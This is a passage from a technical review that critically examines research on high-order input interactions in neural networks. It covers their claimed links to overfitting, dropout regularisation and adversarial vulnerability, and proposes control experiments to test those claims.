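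The existing experiments provide enough data to compare the two spectra directly, because each input's 1,024 scores determine both. Computing both at each saved epoch would show whether the U shape persists while the subset orders change. It would also give the spectrum at random starting weights, which Deng and colleagues did not measure, although only for ten variables in a nearly complete input.

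## High-order interactions and overfitting

Quanshi Zhang's group argues that networks overfit because they learn high-order interactions, which fit particular training examples but not new ones. In most of this work, order means subset order, the number of input variables in an interaction. There is good evidence that high-order interactions vary more between inputs than low-order ones, and that networks learn more of them when they memorise, but much less evidence that these interactions make a network less accurate on new data.

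### Why large patterns should generalise worse

Large patterns far outnumber small ones, and each occurs in fewer examples. Twenty-five features form 300 pairs and about 1.08 million sets of eight. Suppose there are 1,500 examples and each feature is present in half of them, independently of the others. A pair then occurs in about 375 examples and a set of eight in about six. If the labels are coin tosses, no pair will predict them perfectly. But a set of eight that occurs in six examples has a 1 in 32 chance of having the same label in all of them. Tens of thousands of these sets will therefore look like perfect rules, but none will predict the labels of new examples better than chance.

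The argument is weaker for real features because they are not independent. Eyes, nose and mouth usually appear together, so a pattern of all three can be almost as common as any one of them. The argument therefore applies more to arbitrary combinations of features than to the parts of a familiar object.

Small changes to the input also disturb large patterns more. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, model a conjunction as a product with one factor per variable, where every factor is 1 on the original input. Adding Gaussian noise to the input changes each factor slightly. In the simplest case, the product of s factors still averages 1, but its variance is

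(1 + δ²/α²)^s − 1,

where δ is the size of the noise and α is the distance between a variable and its baseline. If δ/α is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.30 for one variable, 0.73 for five and 1.17 for ten, which is more than the effect itself.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the variance grows roughly exponentially with order, but this holds only for strong noise. When δ/α is 0.1, the variance grows almost in proportion to the order, from 0.010 for one variable to 0.105 for ten. They define an interaction as inconsistent if it pushes some inputs towards a class and others away from it, but their proof does not show that high-order interactions do this. Even when δ/α is 0.3, a product of ten variables changes sign in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, because one of its factors has to fall below zero.

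In experiments that added noise to real inputs, the variance rose roughly exponentially. Part of the increase may come from how dividends are computed, since independent errors in the scores double a dividend's variance with each added variable.

### Comparing training and test data

Zhou and colleagues test whether interactions generalise by comparing their average effects on training and test images of the same class. For each set of m variables, they average the set's dividend separately over the training images and the test images. To calculate the similarity at order m, they sum the overlap between the two averages across all sets of that size, then divide by the sum of the larger values. They treat positive and negative effects separately, so effects of opposite sign do not overlap.

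For example, suppose one interaction has a training average of 0.4 and a test average of 0.3, and another has a training average of −0.2 and a test average of 0.1. The first interaction's averages overlap by 0.3, and the second's don't overlap because their signs differ. The similarity is the total overlap divided by 0.7, which is the sum of the first interaction's larger average, 0.4, and the sizes of both of the second's averages, 0.2 and 0.1. This gives 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Identical averages would give 1.

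Zhou and colleagues found that similarity was usually higher at low orders than at high ones. They tested seven-layer perceptrons on the census and television data, and AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on MNIST. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report the same decline in three image networks and in BERT-Tiny, a small language model. Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, found it in LeNet, AlexNet and two VGG networks on four image datasets.

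However, the similarity can fall with order even if training and test images have exactly the same interactions. Both averages contain sampling error, which matters most when an interaction's effects on different images nearly cancel. Suppose the researchers average over 100 training images and 100 test images from the same distribution, and all the quantities are normally distributed. The expected similarity then depends on how large the true averages are compared with the variation between images:

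| Typical true average, relative to the variation between images | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.17 |

A low value therefore means that an interaction has no consistent effect across images, and its effect may vary as much within the training set as between training and test data. To isolate overfitting, researchers should first compare two random halves of the training set. Only a lower value between training and test images than between the two halves would show that the network treats training images differently from new ones.

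The measure also depends on what counts as the same interaction. A set of patches refers to fixed positions in the image, so a dog's face counts as a different interaction when it appears in different patches. A large set is less likely than a small one to cover the same parts of the object in two photographs, even if the network recognises the object in the same way in both. This problem is smaller for tabular data, where each variable has the same meaning in every example.

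### Two distributions of interactions

Cheng and colleagues argue that generalisable interactions become steadily weaker as order increases, while non-generalisable ones have a spindle-shaped distribution, with most of their strength at middle orders. Their evidence includes the two phases of training, in which a second spindle appears as the loss gap widens.

They also created spindles directly by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of trained image networks. The interactions changed most at middle orders, and stronger noise caused larger changes. Random changes to the weights carry no information about the task, so they are a reasonable example of changes that should not generalise. But any roughly random change would produce a spindle, so the experiment does not show that the interactions learned late in ordinary training are of this kind.

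Cheng and colleagues separate the two groups in a real network by fitting the sum of two curves to its interaction strengths. One curve, the spindle, is proportional to C(αn,m), where m is the order and α adjusts the effective number of variables. The other, which decays, comes from the noise model of learning, which penalises large sets. The fit has four adjustable parameters and, with ten variables, has to match 20 strengths, one positive and one negative at each order. When they added more noise to the weights, the fitted spindle grew and the decaying curve changed little.

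This test shows that the method can detect added noise, but it assigns the labels "generalisable" and "non-generalisable" from the shape of each curve, without checking whether the interactions in the decaying part also occur in test data. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot classify individual interactions, so the decaying part may include some that do not generalise, and the spindle may include some that do.

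The two curves also don't necessarily make the highest orders the least reliable. If the decaying part halves at each order and the spindle is proportional to C(10,m), the spindle's share of the total peaks at order 7 and then falls. Its share would keep rising up to order 10 only if the decaying part shrank more than tenfold from order 9 to order 10. The decline in similarity at the highest orders may therefore need another explanation, such as sampling error.

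### Looking for the interaction in a second network

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, score each interaction separately. They train a second network on the test data and compute the same interaction in both networks for the same input. The interaction counts as generalisable if its strength in the second network exceeds a threshold and its sign is the same in both. They reason that a pattern a network can learn from the test data alone is probably a real feature of the task.

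Using this score, they describe three phases of training. The network first loses many interactions that do not generalise and learns a few simple ones that do. It then learns increasingly complex interactions that generalise less well, although the test loss still falls. In the third phase, most new interactions are complex and do not generalise, and the gap between training and test loss widens. They conclude that these interactions directly cause the gap.

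The timing supports a connection, but both trends could result from the network memorising its training examples. The test also doesn't separate whether the test data contain a pattern from whether a second network happens to learn it. CIFAR-10's test set, for example, is a fifth the size of its training set, so a second network trained on it may miss a real pattern for lack of examples. A suitable control would be to train another network on the original training data from different starting weights. If that network also lacked the high-order interactions, their absence from the second network would have little to do with the test data.

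The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this would often happen. They found that overfitting adds high-order interactions to only some inputs, which they call confusing samples. On these inputs, the positive and negative effects largely cancel. They identify confusing samples by the average order of a network's interactions on each input, weighted by interaction strength. Their plots of this average showed very different confusing samples for two networks with similar accuracy, even when the networks had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights.

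Confusing samples only partly overlap with hard samples, those with the highest average loss during training. Some hard samples have very few interactions, so the network has little basis for any answer. Some confusing samples also have many low-order interactions that do not cancel, and the network classifies them confidently. High-order interactions on a sample therefore do not mean that the network will misclassify it.

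Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between networks' confusing samples to the early layers. They copied these layers from a trained network into two others, then trained the remaining layers on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Copying only the first layer was enough to give the two networks similar confusing samples. Networks with the same early layers also had similar confusing samples when their later layers or overall architectures differed.

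The copied layers had already been trained, so they contain learned features as well as the effects of random starting weights. For images, the masked variables are patches of a network's internal features, so two networks that share the layers before the masking point also share these variables. That alone could make their interactions more similar. Masking pixels instead would show how much of the similarity remains.

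If high-order interactions are specific to each network, averaging the scores of several networks should weaken them, because the dividends of an average score are the averages of the networks' dividends. With nine networks, interactions that vary independently around zero would shrink to about a third of their usual size, while shared ones would stay the same. If high-order interactions shrank much more than low-order ones and the loss gap narrowed, this would support the group's explanation without training on masked images.

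### Training on wrong labels

Training on wrong labels is a more direct way to make a network memorise. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels wrong. Networks trained on more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions.

This result is more informative than the summed strengths in the two-phase studies because Zhou and colleagues average over all subsets of a given size, so the result cannot come from the large number of middle-sized subsets. It also has a plausible mechanism. A network that memorises the wrong label of one image without changing its answers for similar images needs a pattern that distinguishes that image from the others, and a combination of many features can provide one.

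The label-noise experiment shows that memorising strengthens high-order interactions. It does not establish that these interactions cause memorising, and a network could also need them to learn a real pattern in the data. The results therefore support using strong high-order interactions as a possible sign of overfitting, provided that the task does not require them.

Networks trained with fewer wrong labels also reached their final low-order interactions sooner. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as faster learning, but they compare each network with its own final state. If wrong labels keep changing a network's interactions late in training, its early interactions will resemble its final ones less, even if it learned useful patterns just as quickly. Comparing every network with the final state of one trained on clean labels would avoid this problem.

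### Dropout and the survival of large sets

Dropout provides evidence from outside the Shanghai group. It switches off each variable with probability p, so all k members of a set survive with probability (1−p)^k. At p = 0.5, a single variable survives half the time, a set of three one time in eight, and a set of ten about one time in 1,000.

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) defines an interaction as the part of a function's variation that no smaller set of variables can explain. For independent inputs of +1 and −1, each interaction is a single Fourier term, and its order is the term's degree. The paper shows that dropout on the inputs multiplies the average effect of a k-variable product by the probability that all k variables are kept, which falls as k grows. Dropout reduces the corresponding gradients by the same factor, so the network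 learns higher-order interactions more slowly.

Most software also multiplies the surviving inputs by 1/(1−p) to keep their average unchanged. This restores the average effect of a simple product but makes the effect vary more from one dropout mask to the next. At p = 0.5, the variance equals the squared effect for one variable, 7 times the squared effect for a product of three, and 1,023 times for a product of ten. A squared loss penalises this variation, so dropout still discourages products of many variables.

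Lengerich and colleagues argue that as order rises, the falling probability that an interaction survives dropout effectively cancels the growing number of possible interactions. This overstates the effect at ordinary dropout rates. With 25 variables and a dropout rate of 0.5, the number of sets multiplied by their survival probability is 12.5 at order 1 and 75 at order 2, and it peaks at order 8. The dropout rate would have to exceed 0.92 for this product to decline from order 1 onwards. Dropout therefore shifts the balance towards low orders, but at ordinary rates it does not remove the numerical advantage of larger sets.

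Lengerich and colleagues measured how dropout affects spurious interactions by training networks on 1,500 examples of pure noise. Each example had 25 random inputs and a random target, so any interaction a network learned was spurious. They then approximated each network with a series of decision trees, first allowing only single-variable effects, then pairs, and then larger sets. Input dropout and hidden-unit dropout both reduced the total effect, with the largest reductions at higher orders. In wider networks, with 128 units per layer instead of 32, input dropout remained effective but hidden-unit dropout had little effect.

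The last result fits the theory, because when dropout is applied to hidden units, k counts those units rather than inputs. One hidden unit can combine many inputs, so hidden-unit dropout does not necessarily break up a large input interaction. Wide networks may also have several units that compute similar functions, so dropping one has less effect.

In a 2020 study, Quanshi Zhang's group also predicted that dropout weakens large patterns more than small ones, but measured the reduction mainly at low context orders. This does not contradict Lengerich and colleagues, because a large set of interacting variables is not the same as a large context.

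### When dropout removes useful interactions

If dropout helps by removing false interactions, it should do harm when the true interactions are important. Lengerich and colleagues tested this on a collection of newsgroup posts sorted into 20 classes. They added k random features and a 21st class, which was the correct answer whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. These are the test accuracies for the last two cases:

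| Added features | No dropout | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The differences are too small to identify the best rate. Except at 0.625, all the accuracies in each row lie within two percentage points of one another, and their standard deviations over five runs are between one and three points. With three added features, rates of 0.125 and 0.25 tie. The added class also becomes rarer as k increases, covering half of the examples for k = 1 but only an eighth for k = 3. The experiment therefore changes the importance of the interaction as well as its order.

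Their second test used data on demand for New York's shared bicycles, which depends on combinations of variables, such as the hour and the day of the week. Networks did best on new data with no dropout, and worse with high dropout rates. This shows that suppressing interactions does not always improve generalisation. However, the dataset is large, so the networks may have needed less protection against overfitting, and the true interactions involve only two or three variables.

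Other methods of reducing overfitting target high-order interactions less strongly than dropout does. In the noise experiment, weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced these interactions modestly. When Lengerich and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to match dropout, training became unstable, and at the highest settings the networks learned only a constant. Early stopping helped reduce overfitting without any penalty aimed at interaction order, because networks tended to learn simple effects first.

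### The loss gap in order-modified networks

Deng and colleagues changed the interactions directly, using their added losses to train low-order and high-order networks. Here, order means context order. In 2025 they published the training losses and loss gaps, which add up to the test loss:

| Dataset and network | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.093 + 0.384 = 0.477 | 0.004 + 0.580 = 0.584 | 0.004 + 0.761 = 0.765 |
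| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.059 + 0.396 = 0.455 | 0.002 + 0.507 = 0.509 | 0.002 + 0.614 = 0.616 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.188 + 1.66 = 1.85 | 0.016 + 2.76 = 2.78 | 0.027 + 2.88 = 2.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.226 + 1.75 = 1.98 | 0.006 + 2.98 = 2.99 | 0.011 + 3.35 = 3.36 |

The loss gap is smallest for the low-order network and largest for the high-order one in all four comparisons. Low-order networks fit the training data less closely, which usually narrows the gap, but their test loss is also lower. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it is 18 per cent below that of the normal network. The smaller gap therefore does not mean worse performance on new data, at least as measured by the loss.

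In the group's earlier experiments with the same kinds of networks, the low-order AlexNet was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the normal one, and the high-order AlexNet was about as accurate. If these figures also apply to the networks in the table, the low-order network makes slightly more mistakes than the normal one despite its lower test loss, and the high-order network makes about as many.

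Overconfidence can explain this. The loss depends on the probability that a network assigns to the correct class, so a confident mistake adds much more to it than a less confident one. If correct answers added nothing to the test loss, the accuracies from the earlier experiments would imply an average loss per mistake of 3.7 for the low-order AlexNet, 5.1 for the normal one and 6.8 for the high-order one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 2.6, 0.6 and 0.1 per cent for the correct class. Correct answers do add something, so the true probabilities would be somewhat higher.

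Scaling up a network's scores can produce the same pattern while changing only the overall size of its interactions. For example, if a two-class classifier gets every training example and 90 per cent of test examples right, and its log odds are always 3 in favour of the class it chooses, its training loss is 0.049 and its loss gap is 0.30. Doubling the log odds lowers the training loss to 0.002 and raises the loss gap to 0.60. The accuracy stays the same, and so does J^(m), because it does not depend on the overall size of the interactions.

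Researchers could test this explanation by dividing each network's class scores by a constant chosen to minimise that network's loss on separate validation data. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged. If the three networks then had similar test losses, the original differences would come mostly from confidence. If the high-order networks still had a higher loss, their probabilities would also be less informative about which answers are correct.

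Weaker fitting may still explain part of the difference between the low-order and normal networks. The low-order AlexNet has 23 times the normal network's training loss on CIFAR-10, and stopping the normal network's training earlier might produce a similar gap. A fair comparison would stop it when its training loss reached 0.093, the same as the low-order network's. Weaker fitting does not explain the high-order AlexNet's larger gap, because that network has the same training loss as the normal one.

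The high-order networks' training loss equals the normal networks' on CIFAR-10 and is higher on Tiny-ImageNet, so these image results also do not support Deng and colleagues' general claim that high-order networks fit best. The clearest support for that claim comes from a perceptron trained on the television data. Its high-order version reached nearly perfect training accuracy, while its validation loss rose sharply and its validation accuracy stayed level. The low-order version had similar training and validation curves. Deng and colleagues report that the final test accuracies were close for all versions, which again suggests that the versions differed more in confidence than in the number of mistakes.

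Even a real difference in generalisation would not show that interaction order caused it, because the added losses also train the networks on masked images. This could reduce overfitting in the low-order network, as other training on altered images does. The high-order network may instead come to rely on details found only in complete training photographs.

### Tasks with a high-order rule

High order does not by itself prevent generalisation, because networks can learn a high-order rule from a sample of examples and apply it to the rest. In parity experiments by Abbe and colleagues, networks with starting weights of +1 and −1 learned the parity of all 50 inputs. These inputs have about 10^15 possible combinations, far too many to memorise, but the same 50-variable interaction gives the correct answer for every one.

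This counterexample depends on unusual starting weights, so it does not show that ordinary networks find such rules easily. A network that has difficulty finding the true rule can also still learn false ones. Lengerich and colleagues point out that when there are many possible interactions, a network is more likely to learn some interaction but less likely to choose the correct one. Ordinary networks can therefore do badly on parity and still overfit with high-order interactions.

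Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer perceptron on known conjunctions of different sizes among ten variables. The network usually learned small conjunctions directly. For large conjunctions, it first learned a mixture of low-order interactions, then learned higher-order ones and gradually removed the low-order interactions that were not part of the rule. They see this indirect learning process as a reason high-order interactions generalise badly.

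But the training set contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so there were no new inputs left to test generalisation. The detour shows only that large conjunctions take longer to learn. One reason is that they have little effect on the loss. A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.25 on a two-variable conjunction but only 0.001 on a ten-variable one, because the ten-variable conjunction equals 1 for a single input. Holding out that input would not make a fair test, because the target would be 0 for every remaining example and the network would have no evidence of the rule.

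Parity would be a better target because half of the inputs have each label, whatever the order of the parity. Researchers could train normal, low-order and high-order networks on parities of two, five and ten variables, using part of the inputs for training and the rest for testing. Parity of all ten variables has the same interaction strength at every context order, so a loss that suppresses the highest orders conflicts with the true rule. If the low-order network had a narrow loss gap but poor test accuracy, suppressing high orders would have prevented it from learning the rule, and the narrow gap would not indicate better generalisation.

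## High-order interactions and adversarial vulnerability

An adversarial perturbation is a slight change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute one by projected gradient descent (PGD). The method calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. It repeats this many times, keeping each pixel within a bound ε of its original value. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

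Quanshi Zhang's group argues that such attacks work mainly by disrupting high-order interactions. In most of this work, order means context order.

### Splitting the damage by order

The output is an exact sum of single effects and weighted pair interactions, so the change in the output under attack is a sum of the same kind. In their 2021 paper on adversarial robustness, Ren and colleagues write it as

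v(N) on the original image − v(N) on the attacked image = Σ_i Δμ_i + Σ_(i≠j) Σ_m w^(m) · ΔI^(m)(i,j),

where Δ means the value for the original image minus the value for the attacked one. The term v(∅) cancels because the two images are identical once every patch is masked. They also leave out the single effects Δμ_i, since one pixel usually matters little on its own.

Ren and colleagues measured ΔI^(m) in six image networks trained on ImageNet: three ResNets, a Wide-ResNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They used a normal version of each network and an adversarially trained version, which had learned from attacked images with their correct labels. They also measured it in PointNet++, which classified point clouds. The attacks used an ε of 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range, and steps of 2/255. To make the images comparable, they adjusted each attack to have a similar effect, which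 for untargeted attacks meant lowering the correct class's raw score by about 8.

In the normal ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while interactions below 0.5n decreased only a little. High-order interactions that supported the wrong class grew. The same pattern appeared with a baseline of zero and in a ResNet-50 trained with random noise as a defence. Deng and colleagues also found this pattern in normal networks on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet.

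Lengthening the attack from 4 to 32 steps raised the change from 0.23 to 0.61 at order 0.95n and from 0.05 to 0.15 at order 0.7n. Both roughly tripled, so longer attacks did not concentrate the change any further at the highest order.

### How much each order adds to the damage

These averages leave out the weights w^(m), which are small at high orders. Ren and colleagues give each order's share of the total change in ResNet-18 at eleven orders. Multiplying each share by its weight, then rescaling, shows how much each order contributes to the change in the output. The table gives six of the eleven orders, in per cent:

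| Context order | Normal: change in interaction | Normal: contribution to output | Adversarially trained: change in interaction | Adversarially trained: contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3n | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.5n | 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.7n | 7 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9n | 22 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.95n | 38 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

In the normal network, the contribution is roughly constant for orders of 0.7n and above, although the interactions change most at the highest orders. In the adversarially trained network, it peaks near the middle orders. The calculation assumes that the changes have the same sign at every order, and it depends on starting the decomposition from a blank image rather than the complete one.

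The changes are also too large to be typical of all pairs of patches. If they were, pair interactions alone would lower the log-probability of the correct class by more than 100. The attack lowered that class's raw score by only about 8, so a competing class's score would have to rise by more than 90, which is implausible. The 200 pairs sampled per image must therefore interact much more strongly than average. They were probably close neighbours, as in the group's later experiments, which used the same sampling method.

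### The proof that high orders are more sensitive

Ren and colleagues support their measurements with a proposition from information theory. They replace the score v(S) with an entropy, which measures how uncertain the predicted class is when only the variables in S are visible.

The drop in entropy from v(S) to v(S∪{i}) is the information that i provides about the class when only the context is known. The drop from v(S∪{j}) to v(S∪{i,j}) is the information that i provides when j is also known. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives Δv, so Δv is the information about the class that i and j share, given the context. Averaging Δv over contexts of size m gives I^(m)(i,j).

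For example, suppose there are two equally likely classes and no context. If i and j are copies of each other and each determines the class, the shared information is 1 bit. If the class depends only on whether i and j differ, neither is informative alone, and the shared information is −1 bit. (The printed proof has two sign errors, but they cancel and the result is correct.)

The proposition is an identity that holds for any set of images, attacked or not, so it cannot show that attacks affect some orders more than others. That conclusion comes from an informal argument that a larger context contains more perturbed pixels and is therefore affected more by the attack. Ren and colleagues say in their introduction that they "partially prove" the result, but later present the proposition as a theoretical proof of it.

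Entropy is also a poor substitute for the score when the network is under attack. The argument for using it is that entropy falls as the log-probability of the correct class rises, provided the network's prediction is correct. A successful attack makes the prediction wrong, and the network may then be confident in the wrong class, so both entropy and the correct class's log-probability are low.

### Small contexts contain little of the attack

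The informal argument reflects how interactions are measured as much as how networks behave. Masking a patch also hides its perturbation, so at context order m the network receives the perturbation on at most m + 2 patches. With n = 256 patches, that is about 11 per cent of the attacked image at order 0.1n and 96 per cent at order 0.95n. Low-order interactions could look robust because most of the attack is hidden when they are measured.

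Let D(k) be the average damage to the score when k random patches are visible. Averaged over all pairs,

ΔI^(m) = D(m+2) − 2D(m+1) + D(m).

The change is zero at every order if each visible patch adds the same damage, and it is the same nonzero amount at every order if the damage grows with the square of k. It is concentrated at high orders only if the damage grows faster than that. The missing perturbation is therefore not enough to produce the published pattern by itself, but two features of the experiment could make the damage accelerate.

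PGD optimizes the perturbation for the complete image. Hiding most of the patches changes how the network processes the rest, so the perturbation may lose much of its effect. An attack optimized for images with a tenth of their patches visible might do more damage at low orders.

The other is the use of log-probability as the score. Suppose the log odds of the correct class are 10 whenever at least half of the image is visible, and the attack subtracts an amount proportional to the number of visible patches, reaching 12 on the complete image. The perturbed patches do not interact on the log-odds scale. They do interact in log-probability, which hardly changes while the log odds are well above zero and falls steadily once they are well below. The change in interaction therefore peaks at about 0.83n, where the log odds cross zero, and at 0.5n it is only 7 per cent as large.

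A better test would perturb the same number of visible patches at every order. For example, researchers could perturb i, j and only 18 context patches at every order from 18 upwards. If the change in interaction still increased with order, that would show that larger contexts make interactions more fragile. For lower orders, they could perturb only i and j, which is possible in any context. They would also need to design a new attack for each masked image, because a perturbation made for the complete image would still be more effective at high orders. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show whether the pattern is specific to attacks.

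### Why adversarial training is said to work

Attacks on adversarially trained networks change high-order interactions less, relative to the other orders. Ren and colleagues attribute this to low-order interactions that are specific to one category. Their evidence is a ratio they call disentanglement,

|average of Δv(i,j,S) over contexts| / average of |Δv(i,j,S)| over contexts,

which they compute for each order and average over pairs and images. It is 1 if a pair has the same kind of effect, positive or negative, in every context, and 0 if its effects cancel completely. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios than normal ones, especially at low orders.

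Their example is a photograph of a peacock. If small groups of patches already indicate a peacock, an attacker will find it hard to combine them into the high-order interactions of a bicycle, so the attack has to change the low-order interactions too. They use this account to revise an earlier view that adversarial training teaches networks the overall shape of objects. They argue that the features these networks learn are mostly local shapes.

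But the ratio measures only how consistent a pair's effects are across contexts. A pair of patches could raise the score for peacock in every context without being specific to peacocks, because it could also raise the scores of other birds. Testing the explanation requires comparing the same pair's effects on several classes. Adversarial training may also make the score change more smoothly as patches appear or disappear. That would make a pair's effects more alike across contexts and raise the ratio, even if the interactions were no more specific to a category.

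### Removing pixels from attacked images

Ren and colleagues also tried to undo attacks by removing random pixels. In theory, removing a fraction α of the n variables eliminates all interactions of order above about (1−α)n. In the normally trained ResNet-18, removing 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the pixels restored the correct answer for 20, 36 and 44 per cent of attacked images. Cutout, which hides one square covering a quarter of the image, did so for only 7 per cent. In the adversarially trained version, the figures were 22, 34 and 39 per cent for random removal and 24 per cent for cutout.

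They conclude that removing high-order interactions is the more basic defence. But they filled each missing pixel with the average of its surroundings, which also smooths away fine perturbations. They had also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so the attacked images were probably close to the point where the network's answer changes. Many kinds of disturbance could then have changed the answer back. Blurring the images or adding noise without removing pixels would test these explanations.

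### Attacking networks with different spectra

Adversarial accuracy on complete inputs avoids the problem of hidden perturbations. Deng and colleagues measured it in 2021 for five-layer and eight-layer perceptrons trained with their added losses. The low-order networks combined a loss that strengthens orders up to 0.5n with one that weakens orders above 0.6n, and the high-order networks did the reverse. The middle-order networks had only a loss that strengthens orders from 0.3n to 0.7n. All faced untargeted PGD attacks, with ε = 0.6 and 100 steps for the census data, and ε = 0.2 and 50 steps for the television commercials. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

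| Dataset and network | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, five layers | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| Census, eight layers | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| Commercials, five layers | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| Commercials, eight layers | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in all four rows, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap between the low-order and high-order networks depends heavily on the dataset. It is 35 to 43 percentage points on the census data and only about 8 on the commercials data.

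On the census data, the middle-order networks are more than 20 points less accurate than the normal ones. This does not fit a simple version of the thesis, in which vulnerability comes only from the highest orders, because shifting the spectrum towards the middle should then make a network more robust than a normal one. Deng and colleagues (2025) correctly describe both types as lying between the low-order and high-order networks, but on these data the normal networks are close to the low-order ones and the middle-order networks are much closer to the high-order ones.

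The added losses are another possible explanation, because they train the networks on masked inputs. In tabular data, masking a variable means setting it to its average, which is an ordinary value. The low-order network learns to classify records in which at least half the variables have been set to their averages, while the high-order network learns to treat such records as blank. PGD can also move variables towards their averages, by up to ε. The losses may therefore make the networks more tolerant of, or more sensitive to, changes like the attacker's, whatever their effect on interaction order. The losses also differ in strength, which is 10 for the low-order and middle-order networks and 1 for the high-order ones.

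All sixteen accuracies are below 50 per cent. Both tasks have two classes, so a network that always chose the more common class would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change its answer. The attacks are therefore very strong for these networks, and results at one value of ε may not hold at smaller ones. PGD can also fail when a network's gradients are uninformative, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Testing with attacks that do not use gradients would show whether the low-order networks look more robust for this reason.

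In 2021, Deng and colleagues wrote that order "does not fully determine the adversarial robustness", and noted that adversarial training also makes interactions more robust. In 2025, Deng and colleagues concluded that vulnerability "primarily stems from high-order interactions", but their comparison uses the same sixteen accuracies from small tabular networks. A stronger test would be to attack the low-order and high-order image networks they have already trained, across a range of ε values.

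### Vulnerability without interactions

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial changes without any interactions between its inputs. Suppose the log odds are a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each input by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the log odds by 10, enough to reverse a confident answer. Every pair effect on the log-odds scale is zero, so the whole shift is the sum of small single-input effects, which Ren and colleagues leave out. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that real networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, because they behave too linearly.

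Large conjunctions can still be especially fragile. Suppose ten variables contribute a total of 1 to the score, and an attacker can reduce each variable's factor by 10 per cent. If the variables contribute separately, the total falls by 10 per cent. If they form a single product, it falls to 0.9^10, a loss of 65 per cent. The order that matters here is the subset order, and the result does not depend on masking. It does depend on how the network computes the conjunction. If each factor stays at 1 until its variable has changed substantially, small changes to the variables have no effect.

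Bayesian neural networks provide related evidence about subset order. They draw new weights from a probability distribution for each prediction. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* that this randomness acts like noise in the input and features. Noise disturbs large conjunctions more than small ones, so these networks are less likely to learn the large ones. The result concerns random noise, though, and a network that tolerates such noise can still fail when an attacker perturbs the input in the worst direction.

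### Predictive features and attacks that transfer

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise because networks use patterns in the data that predict the correct class in new images but that a slight perturbation can change. To test this, they perturbed training images towards other classes and labelled them with those classes, so that the labels looked wrong to people. Networks trained only on these images still classified many normal test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained features that are useful for classifying real images.

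This account is compatible with the claim that attacks work through high-order interactions, because a predictive but fragile feature could have any order. It is harder to reconcile with the Shanghai group's wider view that high-order interactions are both vulnerable to attack and bad at generalising. If attacks exploit features that generalise, and do so mainly through high-order interactions, then some of those interactions must generalise too. Both parts of the group's view could still be true if the vulnerable interactions have a high context order and the ones that generalise badly have a high subset order.

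The two approaches also give different explanations for transfer, where an attack made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to networks learning the same fragile features from similar data. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) instead study interactions between parts of the perturbation. They found that perturbations transfer better when their parts interact less, and that penalising these interactions while creating an attack improves transfer. This may be because a perturbation whose parts must work together depends on details of one network, which makes it less likely to affect others.

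In that study, the variables are pieces of the perturbation, and the rest of the image stays visible. The same approach could improve the test of Ren and colleagues' thesis. Researchers could add the perturbation to a complete image one patch at a time and measure how the damage grows. Steady growth would mean that the perturbed patches act almost independently, while accelerating growth would mean that they work together. Since no patches would be hidden, the result could not be an effect of hiding them.
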